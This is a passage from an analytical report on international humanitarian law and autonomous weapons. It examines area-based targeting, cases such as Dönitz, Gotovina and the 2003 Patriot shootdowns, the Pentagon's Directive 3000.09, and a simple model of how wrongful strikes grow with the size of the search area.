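| Verify targets, reduce harm, warn and cancel (57(2)) | Yes, though the United States accepts a duty to take "feasible precautions", not "all" of them |
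| Proportionality (51(5)(b), 57(2)) | Yes |
| Take constant care to spare civilians (57(1)) | Unclear |

Schmitt and Widmar add that the customary rules on targeting are very similar whether a state is fighting another state or an armed group. How lawyers classify a war therefore matters much less than it did in Vietnam, when it affected how much law applied. *Military objectives*, a page from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that in 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, listed the test for a military objective among the customary rules that bind all parties to a conflict with an armed group.

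### When the ground is the target

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

| Basis | Example |
|---|---|
| Nature | An ammunition depot |
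| Use | A house that now serves as a command post |
| Purpose | A civilian runway that an army is about to start using |
| Location | A mountain pass on the enemy's only supply route |

"Location" here means that the object's own position helps one side to fight. A farmhouse does not meet this criterion merely by being inside a kill box, because being inside a boundary that the attacker drew contributes nothing to the enemy's military action.

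Eight governments declared when they joined the treaty that land can qualify as a target: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom. The British declaration, printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), refers to "a specific area of land", which suggests something smaller than a province. Germany's declaration requires the land to meet every part of the test. France's requires a "decisive" advantage, a higher standard than the treaty's "definite" one. Spain's mentions only capturing or holding territory.

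Suppose an enemy division can reach the front only by a road over a mountain pass. The pass contributes to military action because the division needs it to reach the front, and blocking it offers a definite advantage, perhaps two days' delay. The opposing army may therefore bring a cliff down onto the road. If the division has already crossed, or snow has closed the pass until spring, blocking the road may gain nothing, in which case the pass is no longer a military objective.

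A shepherd on the road is still a civilian. The test in Article 52(2) applies to objects, so her location does not change her status, and the army may not shoot her for being there. It may still bring down the cliff if it has taken feasible precautions and the expected harm to her and anyone else is not excessive compared with the delay it would cause.

One test of whether an attack targets the ground is whether it would achieve anything if nobody were there. Setting off a rockfall blocks a road whether or not anyone is using it. A sniper who shoots anyone crossing a line does nothing to the ground, so he can't defend the shooting by calling the ground a military objective. Mines and occasional shellfire are harder to classify because they close a road by threatening whoever uses it. Armies treat both as neutralising the land, and governments have added special rules for mines.

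### Doubt about the people

Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have civilian uses, probably including a bread van. An order to presume that everyone in a zone is hostile reverses both rules. The presence of guerrillas in the zone does not change this, because under Article 50(3) a population remains civilian even if some fighters live in it.

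Governments disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that people are protected. The United Kingdom applies it only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and holds that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. France has a similar reservation about its troops' safety. Until 2023, the American law of war manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the current version, which Schmitt quotes, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

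Being in a forbidden area is sometimes information of this kind. If nobody has farmed the strip between two trench lines for two years, a figure crawling across it at night is probably a soldier, and a sentry may take that into account. But the sentry can also consider a white flag, or that the figure is the size of a child. An area-based definition excludes such evidence because it identifies targets by location alone.

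Location is much weaker evidence in a place where many civilians have stayed, such as Antonivka.

The United States and Israel hold that every member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, while the ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. The American and Israeli view makes T, the set of lawful targets, larger, but the attacker must still establish that someone is a member, and living in a village that the group controls doesn't establish that.

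An order to kill everyone in an area would be unlawful even if they were all soldiers, because Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors.

### What a warning changes

The duty to warn civilians in Article 57(2)(c) is one of several precautions, so an army that has dropped warning leaflets must still verify its targets and limit civilian harm. Under Article 57(5), none of these precautions can be read as permission to attack civilians.

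Civilians who ignore a leaflet telling them to leave keep their protection, whatever their reason for staying. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, they lose it only by taking a direct part in hostilities.

Someone who stays on purpose to shield a military objective is a more difficult case. According to Schmitt, the ICRC does not count voluntary human shields as direct participants, while the United States interprets direct participation more broadly. But even a broad interpretation depends on what the person is doing, and an order that tests only for location doesn't distinguish a voluntary shield from a woman who stayed to look after her bedridden mother. An enemy that forces civilians to act as shields is breaking the law, but under Article 51(8) the attacker still has its own duties towards those civilians.

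A warning can legitimately affect the proportionality assessment. If most residents leave, the attacker can expect to harm fewer civilians, and an attack that would have been excessive before the warning may be lawful afterwards. But the commander has to consider how many people are likely to be there, not how many would be there if everyone had obeyed. In Antonivka, about half the residents stayed through months of warnings and attacks.

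Some warnings are unlawful because Article 51(2) prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The messages warning people in Kherson to expect attacks on any moving vehicle look more like such threats than precautions, given the UN commission's finding that the operators were trying to spread terror.

The Protocol's area-based rules add protection. Under Article 59, the authorities can declare a town near the front a non-defended locality, open for the enemy to occupy, if they remove all combatants and mobile weapons, make no hostile use of fixed military installations, and ensure that nobody there fights or supports military operations. The authorities must describe the town's boundaries as precisely as possible, and the enemy must not attack it. If the town stops meeting the conditions, civilians there keep their ordinary protection. An attacker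 that wrongly treats an area as protected may miss a lawful target, but wrongly treating it as a free-fire zone can kill civilians.

### War zones at sea

Under Article 49(3), these rules apply to naval warfare only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. Other law governs attacks on ships at sea, where navies have often declared zones and attacked what they found inside.

In 1946, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg considered attacks on ships in declared zones when it judged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. Germany had accepted a 1936 protocol under which a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. During the war, Germany declared operational zones, and Dönitz ordered his crews to sink neutral ships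 inside them without warning.

The Nuremberg tribunal treated British and neutral merchant ships differently. It declined to convict Dönitz for his submarine campaign against British ships because they carried guns, reported the positions of submarines and had orders to ram them if possible. Neutral ships had only entered a war zone, and the tribunal held that the order to sink them violated the 1936 protocol. It reasoned that governments knew about the war zones of the First World War when they wrote the rules and had made no exception for such zones.

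The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison, but they did not base the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. Their reason was evidence of how Britain and the United States had fought at sea. The British Admiralty had ordered its forces to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz had told the tribunal that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

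That makes the ruling an awkward precedent, since one could argue that a rule broken by several of the main navies had stopped being law. The judges' reading of the text is still persuasive, and similar reasoning applies to Additional Protocol I. Its drafters met between 1974 and 1977, when free-fire zones had recently been used, and wrote no exception for such zones.

Navies have kept declaring zones. In the 1982 Falklands War, Britain announced a zone 200 nautical miles in radius around the islands and said it would regard any ship there without permission as hostile. A British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 people. The ship's location caused a long political argument, but under the law of naval warfare an enemy warship is a lawful target inside or outside such a zone.

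In 1994 a group of lawyers and naval experts restated the law in the San Remo Manual, which is influential but not a treaty. It allows exclusion zones as an exceptional measure, but the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone must be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. The navy must announce it publicly and provide any safe passage that neutral ships need. An officer may reasonably become suspicious of a tanker that enters the zone and ignores repeated radio calls, but entering does not in itself make the tanker a target.

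The manual doesn't allow a navy to rely on a zone's boundary alone to identify targets, even though an area-based definition should be easiest to justify at sea, where nobody lives and most ships can go around a zone.

### The 200-metre standard

In the Gotovina case, judges used a spatial rule to work out what gunners had been aiming at. In August 1995, Croatian forces commanded by General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns while retaking territory from Croatian Serbs. Gotovina had ordered his forces to put the towns under artillery fire, but the order did not specify whether to target the towns themselves or the military objectives in them.

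The trial judges at the ICTY accepted that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military objective could have been aimed at it, and treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In 2011 they concluded that the Croatian forces had treated whole towns as targets, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and another commander, Mladen Markač, to 18.

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, which in a town can include hundreds of homes. The 200-metre standard was therefore lenient towards the gunners, because a shell that hit an apartment 190 metres from a barracks did not count against them. It could also be unfair to them, because a shell aimed at a military target from long range might miss by more than 200 metres.

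In 2012 the appeals judges unanimously rejected the standard. The trial judges had not linked the figure to any evidence they had heard, and they had applied it to every town although the guns fired from different distances. By three votes to two, the appeals judges then found the remaining evidence insufficient and acquitted both men. The majority thought that some of the shells that landed far from identified targets might have been aimed at moving ones, such as military vehicles, and that the order could be read as covering only military objectives.

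The two dissenting judges, Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar, thought the other evidence still supported the convictions. Pocar also complained that the majority had rejected the 200-metre figure without saying what the correct standard was. His criticism seems fair, because a later court assessing where shells landed could not learn from the judgment how to choose a better number.

The appeals judges did not rule out using distance as evidence. A court could measure how widely a particular gun scatters its shells at a given range and compare that with the locations of the craters. Even then, distance would be indirect evidence of what the gunners were aiming at, and the court would have to ask what else was nearby when they fired.

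### Weighing harm against advantage

Proportionality weighs the civilian harm from a particular attack against the military advantage, which requires a different kind of judgment from the rules about targets. According to Schmitt, the harm is excessive when there is a significant imbalance between the two. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so two honest commanders may disagree about a close case.

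The boundary of an area does not show who is near a target or how much the target matters. Destroying the first lorry in an ammunition convoy may hold up an offensive, while destroying the last one after the offensive has failed may achieve very little.

In the Gotovina case, Gotovina's forces had fired twelve shells at an apartment building where the Croatian Serb leader, Milan Martić, might have been. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeals majority objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the strike's military advantage and had made no findings about the damage or casualties it caused. Knowing that a shell was likely to hit a residential area was not enough to decide whether firing it was disproportionate.

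### How much counts as one attack?

The result of the comparison also depends on what an attacker counts as a single attack. Ten governments (the eight that made declarations about land, plus Australia and Belgium) have declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack "as a whole" or in its totality, not from its isolated parts. The statute of the International Criminal Court similarly defines the war crime of disproportionate attack by reference to the "overall" military advantage.

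A feint illustrates the case for this reading. Suppose an army plans to cross a river in the north and first shells a military post in the south, so that the defenders move their reserves there. The southern attack achieves little by itself, but it may make the northern crossing much easier and save lives on both sides. A commander who could count only the value of the southern post might have to give up the feint.

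"The whole" has no obvious limit. If a commander could treat an entire campaign as one attack, the advantage would be winning the war, and hardly any single strike would look excessive by comparison. The treaty's wording counts against this reading. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which suggests something much smaller than a campaign. The advantage must also be concrete and direct, which Schmitt takes to mean clearly identifiable and not hypothetical.

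Anyone who adds up the advantage of several strikes should also add up the harm. Suppose five strikes together would delay an enemy division by two days, and the commander expects each to kill four civilians. The commander should then weigh 20 deaths against the two-day delay. Weighing each strike's four deaths against the full delay would count the same advantage five times. The ten declarations mention only the advantage, but they do not prevent a government from totalling the harm.

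Grouping strikes together also does not justify including one that contributes nothing. If the other strikes would delay the division for two days anyway, the duty to minimise civilian harm requires the attacker to leave out the fifth, even if 20 deaths would not be excessive for the operation as a whole.

Each target in the group must also be a military objective. Most of the declarations apply the "as a whole" reading only to proportionality and precautions, but Canada, France and Spain also apply it to Article 52(2), which defines military objectives. Under their reading, a bridge might qualify because of its place in a larger plan, even if destroying it would offer no definite advantage by itself. Article 51(5)(a) would still prohibit an attacker from treating two separate bridges in a town, and the streets between them, as one target.

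An order to engage vehicles inside a square until noon could lead to a dozen strikes. If each strike counts as a separate attack, someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage as each vehicle appears. If the strikes together count as one attack, the commander has to estimate the total harm and advantage before knowing which vehicles will come or who will be near them.

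## How do existing autonomous weapons use an area in their instructions?

Most autonomous weapons use both an area and a target profile, but how much each limits what the weapon fires at varies widely. A ship's missile-defence gun fires at objects flying towards the ship very fast, and a boundary does little to limit its targets further. A gun tower set to fire at human figures in a border strip depends almost entirely on the strip to limit its targets, because the profile fits everyone.

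One way to compare these weapons is to imagine removing the boundary and ask what each would hit.

| Weapon | Area the operator sets | Target profile | What it might hit with no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a ship | Arcs around the ship | Fast object closing on the ship | Missiles and the occasional aircraft |
| Patriot battery | Sector of sky, with corridors for friendly aircraft | Speed, height and course, and no friendly reply | Missiles, and aircraft that seem to fly like them |
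| Harpy loitering munition | Search area | Emissions from chosen types of radar | Matching radars in any country |
| Brimstone missile in radar mode | Search box | Radar signature of an armoured vehicle | Both sides' armour, and perhaps some civilian vehicles |
| Border sentry gun | Strip of ground | Human figure | Anyone |

The ICRC argues that users should limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and the strike. An incoming missile meets this condition, but a person's status can change within a second if they surrender. The weapons at the bottom of the table are therefore the hardest to use lawfully, and they also rely most on the area.

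### Guarded sectors

The American Phalanx is a typical close-in gun. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, it searches with its own radar, identifies objects approaching fast enough to be a threat, and fires at them. The crew block off the arcs where it would hit the ship's own masts, and they can order it to stop. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. It is not clear whether the crew used automatic mode that night.

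Even this narrow profile matches some wrong targets. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had launched to confuse an Iraqi missile. A few rounds hit the Missouri, which was in the line of fire.

A Patriot battery defends a much larger area of sky. Its radar covers a wedge in front of it, and the crew can mark corridors where friendly aircraft should fly. The computer classifies each object by its speed, height and course, and by whether it answers an electronic challenge, as friendly aircraft are equipped to do. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically, which may be necessary if many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

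According to the ICRC, many autonomous weapons in use today are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. The Patriot missile system was under human supervision when it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the electronic identification challenge, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

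The board found several causes, including a target profile that was too broad. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery was also operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew had poor information about other aircraft in the air.

The sector did not make up for the loose profile, because allied jets flew home through the same airspace the battery was guarding. Flying south through it was therefore no evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The same profile might have done no harm in airspace that no ally used.

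Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators found that the system had misidentified his jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots had shot down two of them, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. When nearly everything in a sector is friendly, false inclusions will make up a large share of the targets a profile selects, even if the profile is almost always right.

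The panel thought that crews had relied too much on automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. A person decided to fire at the Tornado, but had little information beyond the computer's classification. Similarly, the air controller at Nasiriyah had little information beyond what he got from a company commander who knew no more than he did.

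### Search areas

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, its crew programs in a search area and the kinds of radar to attack, and the drone needs no further contact with them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates this capability to the early 1990s and says Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's own definition. Although Harpy's design has been public for decades, there are few public accounts of what it has hit.

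Harpy's target profile is fairly selective, since few civilians own an air-defence radar. The crew use the area mostly to limit whose radars the drone can attack. If they put the boundary in the wrong place, the drone could attack a neutral country's radar, or one of their own side's that uses similar signals.

The area plays a larger role when the British Brimstone missile uses its radar mode. An aircraft's crew define a target area on the ground, and the missile looks for targets only after it reaches that area. It compares its radar returns with the signature of an armoured vehicle and destroys itself if it finds no match. The radar can't distinguish an enemy tank from a friendly tank of the same model, so the crew have to make sure that no friendly tanks are in the area.

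Brimstone's history also shows the difference between what a weapon can do and how armed forces choose to use it. The Royal Air Force added laser guidance for the war in Afghanistan, where crews needed to steer the missile to one vehicle among civilians. In September 2011, the Royal Air Force reported firing a salvo in radar mode at an armoured column out in the desert in southern Libya.

### Strips of ground

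South Korea developed armed sentries for the Demilitarized Zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip between it and North Korea. The best known, Samsung's SGR-A1, has cameras and heat sensors to detect people, a loudspeaker to challenge them and a machine gun. Press reports in the 2000s described a mode in which it could fire without a human decision, but the company said an operator had to approve each shot. Public evidence doesn't establish that it has ever fired by itself.

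Israel put remotely controlled machine guns in towers along the Gaza border in the same decade. In reported use, sensors alert a soldier in a control room, who looks at the video and decides whether to fire. Israeli officers talked early on about giving the guns more autonomy.

If either system fired without approval, its target definition would be almost purely area-based. The argument for such a definition is that nobody is supposed to be in the strip. But in August 2024 a North Korean soldier walked across the border to defect. As an enemy combatant in a forbidden area, he would have met even a stricter definition that tested for a uniform, although he was surrendering. A South Korean sentry could find that out by shouting to him, but a gun that tested only for a human figure would also need a reliable way to recognise surrender.

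### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the 2023 version is still in force.

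That version requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and a geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must stop or get more input from an operator before continuing. Senior officials must check for the same ability before they approve a weapon's development.

This rule makes the area a limit, which is the safest meaning an area can have. A drone that follows its target out of the assigned valley must break off or request instructions. But the rule sets no maximum size or duration, so a weapon that hunts over 500 square kilometres for six hours complies if its commander intended that.

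The directive's standard for mistakes also depends partly on intention. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Under that part of the definition, an officer who presumes that everyone in a valley is hostile makes no mistakes there. The officer would still be breaking the rules, because the definition also covers unacceptable collateral damage and the directive separately requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. But a test that only compared the weapon's strikes with the officer's intentions would not reveal the violation.

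Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible, because a weapon could achieve that by never firing. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions matter more than they may seem to:

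- Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks don't need it, as long as they target objects and not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels don't need it, on the same condition.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers, don't need it.

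The directive doesn't apply to mines at all, so the simplest autonomous weapon is outside the main American policy on autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense widened its exception for defensive weapons in 2023. The 2012 version covered the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. A guarded sector therefore no longer has to surround the people being protected, or contain any people.

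Close-in guns fit this exception well, and Patriot probably does too when its crew supervise it. The case for the exception is that a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and few civilian objects behave like one. But what happened in 2003 is a good reason not to assume that defensive weapons are safe. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the updated directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, according to its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

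The 2023 text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". According to War on the Rocks, officials and commentators often cite a requirement that isn't in the policy. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon, according to Breaking Defense. A sentry gun that chose its own human targets would need senior review, but it could pass.

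### The acquisition basket

Whether a weapon needs that review often depends on whether it counts as semi-autonomous, meaning that it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition is easy to apply to a missile that locks on to a ship before launch, but many missiles lock on after launch. They fly towards where the target should be, switch on a seeker and home in on what it finds.

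The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are the ones the operator chose. The basket is the area where the seeker can detect targets when it switches on.

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy frigate and fires from a long way off, so the missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, the frigate could by then be 10 kilometres in any direction from where it was. Without updates on the way, the seeker might have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres to be sure of finding it. The missile will hit the frigate if it is the only ship there, but if there is also a freighter that the seeker could mistake for the frigate, the missile may hit the freighter.

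A basic anti-ship missile stores no record of which ship the pilot selected. Like an autonomous weapon, it has only a search area and a target type. It will reliably pursue the selected ship only if the area contains nothing else that its seeker would accept as a target. Its targeting rule therefore uses location as a proxy for the pilot's selection.

An area can be a very good proxy for the intended target. A pilot who fires a homing missile at the only ship in an area has effectively selected that ship. Navies have used such missiles for decades. If the directive treated each of them as fully autonomous, senior officials would spend much of their time reviewing ordinary weapons and might pay less attention to unusual ones.

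Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what the operator knows rather than on the weapon itself. For example, two crews might fire the same model of missile, with identical instructions, into boxes of the same size. If the first crew has just watched four enemy tanks drive into its box, it has selected a specific target group, and its missile is semi-autonomous. If the second crew has only heard that there may be tanks in the area, it has selected only a type of target. Its missile is autonomous, because under the directive a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, isn't a specific group.

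The directive requires officials to document whether a weapon falls within an exception much earlier, before formal development and again before it enters service. They can judge how the military intends to use the weapon, but not what will be in the basket at a particular time. To deal with this, the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exception without specific approval. That only works if a commander notices that the information about the tanks is out of date.

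Just Security gives an example of an unclear directive. Aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The article says the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It suggests that such a search would arguably break the link to the original human judgment, even inside a fixed boundary.

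Once the tanks have scattered, a drone can't tell a tank that was in the formation from one that was already parked in the wood. Its operator selected particular tanks, but its instructions now cover any tank in the area. This may not matter legally if the area contains only enemy tanks, since all of them may be lawful targets, but it matters a lot if the target profile is broader, such as lorries. The directive also doesn't specify how probable it must be that the area contains only the chosen targets, so two careful officials could judge the same shot differently.

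### Drones that choose on board

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals heavily, and a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack is useless if jamming blocks that approval. One solution is to let the drone complete the attack on its own.

Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it has also recovered some of these drones and examined their electronics. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a computer powerful enough to select targets, but it is much weaker evidence of the drone's instructions on a given flight, such as where to search or how to distinguish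 military lorries from civilian ones. Reports that the V2U can choose its own targets are therefore credible, but how often it has done so is not established.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is better documented, and its drones were less autonomous. In June 2025, small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, pick out targets with their own cameras and detonate by themselves. An airfield is a very good target area because a large aircraft parked on a bomber base is very likely to be a bomber.

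A 2021 UN report described an earlier case, in which Libyan government forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without needing a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. Its manufacturer, STM, denies this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes. The report doesn't settle the dispute, because a person may have chosen the targets even if the drone could attack without a data link.

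American companies sell drones with similar abilities. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. According to Just Security, the military can run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Presumably, it could also switch the same drone to autonomous use later.

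There are no public reports that the United States has used a fully autonomous weapon to attack, as opposed to defend. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A congressional watchdog also found in an October report that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

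### Filling the Taiwan Strait

The Taiwan Strait, which separates Taiwan from mainland China, is the largest area that American commanders have talked about filling with drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones in the air, on the water and below it would delay the invasion fleet for about a month while other American forces prepared.

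In 2023, the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, with China in mind. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the programme's technological and personnel challenges as "immense". The Pentagon now plans to combine its scattered drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The main deadlines reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) are for choosing a commander, setting up careers in robotics and asking Congress for new powers.

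A senior commander wanted to do this, and the Pentagon is buying drones and reorganising itself to use more of them. There is no public information on what the drones in the strait would treat as a target or how many of them would choose their own targets. Paparo said some of the capabilities were classified.

The strait suits such weapons in some ways. Warships are military objectives by nature, and most merchant ships would probably stay away once the shooting started, so the drones might find few civilians there after the first days. The risk to civilians would be higher during those first days, because the strait is a busy shipping route and the drones would be most useful while the fleet was still crossing.

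Ferries are harder to define as targets. China's armed forces have practised carrying troops and vehicles on large civilian ferries, which would be lawful targets while carrying them. Drones will let those ferries through if the target profile covers only warships, but may sink a ferry full of fleeing families if it covers ferries too. The two kinds of ferry could look much the same from above, and might differ in which port they had left and what they had loaded there.

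An operator who had watched the ports could tell the drones which ferry was which, as long as the radio worked. China would certainly try to jam it. The 2023 directive requires a weapon that can't stay within its commander's intentions to ask an operator or stop, and a drone that has lost contact can only stop. A commander counting on those drones to hold off an invasion would have a strong reason to make the area and the profile broad enough that the drones never had to stop.

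## What kind of specification error is an area definition, and how fast does it grow?

A larger area gives a weapon more lawful targets to find, and usually more civilian vehicles to mistake for them. Four numbers are enough to estimate how the two compare:

- n is the number of lawful targets in the area.
- m is the number of civilian objects there.
- p is the recognition rate, the chance that the weapon strikes a lawful target it comes across.
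- q is the mistake rate, the chance that it strikes a civilian object it comes across.

On average, the weapon will make np lawful strikes and mq wrongful ones, so the lawful share of its strikes is about np / (np + mq).

A pure area rule has no target profile, so the weapon strikes everything inside the boundary. This makes p and q both 1, and the lawful share is n / (n + m), the proportion of lawful targets among everything in the area. Louis Janowski's estimate for the Mekong Delta is a proportion of this kind.

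### A large box and a small one

Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres contains 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones. If a weapon struck every vehicle there, 1 percent of its strikes would be lawful. A weapon that recognises 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes only 1 percent of civilian ones for them would do much better, but more than half of its strikes would still be wrongful. On average, it would make 9 lawful strikes (90 percent of 10) and 9.9 wrongful ones (1 percent of 990).

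Now suppose nine of the military vehicles are close together, and the commander draws a 10-square-kilometre box around them that also contains 11 civilian vehicles. The same weapon makes 8.1 lawful strikes there and 0.11 wrongful ones, or about one wrongful strike for every 74 lawful ones.

The other 90 square kilometres contain one military vehicle and 979 civilian ones. Searching them as well adds 0.9 lawful strikes and 9.79 wrongful ones. To match the small box's ratio of lawful to wrongful strikes across the whole area, the weapon would have to make 81 times fewer mistakes, about one for every 8,100 civilian vehicles. Drawing the small box is much easier, but the commander has to know where the nine vehicles are, and a commander who opens a kill box because nobody has found the targets yet won't know this.

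If the weapon stays in the small box for six hours and 20 civilian vehicles drive in every hour, those vehicles add 1.2 wrongful strikes. This brings the total to 1.31, about twelve times the original figure.

| Area | Rule | Lawful strikes | Wrongful strikes | Lawful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sq km | Strike every vehicle | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 100 sq km | p = 0.9, q = 0.01 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
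| 10 sq km | Strike every vehicle | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| 10 sq km | p = 0.9, q = 0.01 | 8.1 | 0.11 | 99% |
| 10 sq km, six hours of traffic | Strike every vehicle | 9 | 131 | 6% |
| 10 sq km, six hours of traffic | p = 0.9, q = 0.01 | 8.1 | 1.31 | 86% |

The extra hours bring very little benefit unless more military vehicles arrive too. If the weapon found all its lawful targets in the first hour, the other five hours would add, on average, one wrongful strike and no lawful ones.

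Wrongful strikes therefore grow in proportion to both the number of civilian objects and the mistake rate, and they also grow with time if traffic is steady. They grow faster than the width of the target area, because a square with sides twice as long contains four times as many civilian vehicles if they are spread evenly. It also has twice as much boundary for new vehicles to cross.

### What the model assumes

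In the model, the weapon has enough munitions to strike everything it selects. With only five warheads, it couldn't make the 18.9 strikes expected in the large area. If it met the vehicles in random order, it would make about 2.4 lawful strikes and 2.6 wrongful ones before it ran out, so the shortage would reduce the number of wrongful strikes but not their expected share of the total.

Another assumption is that the weapon classifies each vehicle only once. A drone that circles for six hours may classify the same van six times. If each classification has an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking the van for a target, the chance of at least one such mistake is nearly 6 percent.

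The model also treats errors as independent, so mistaking one van doesn't make the weapon any more likely to mistake the next. This assumption doesn't affect the averages, but it does affect the chance of many wrongful strikes. With independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in the small box is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 percent, and six hours of traffic raise it to 73 percent. If all 11 civilian vehicles were instead the same model, so that the weapon mistook either all of them or none, the average would still be 0.11, but it would come from a 1 percent chance of 11 wrongful strikes.

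### Models of search munitions

Military engineers have made similar calculations for decades, mostly to avoid wasting weapons. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, modelled munitions that search an area, recognise targets and attack them autonomously. Each munition can attack only once, so one that hits a bus can't then attack a tank.

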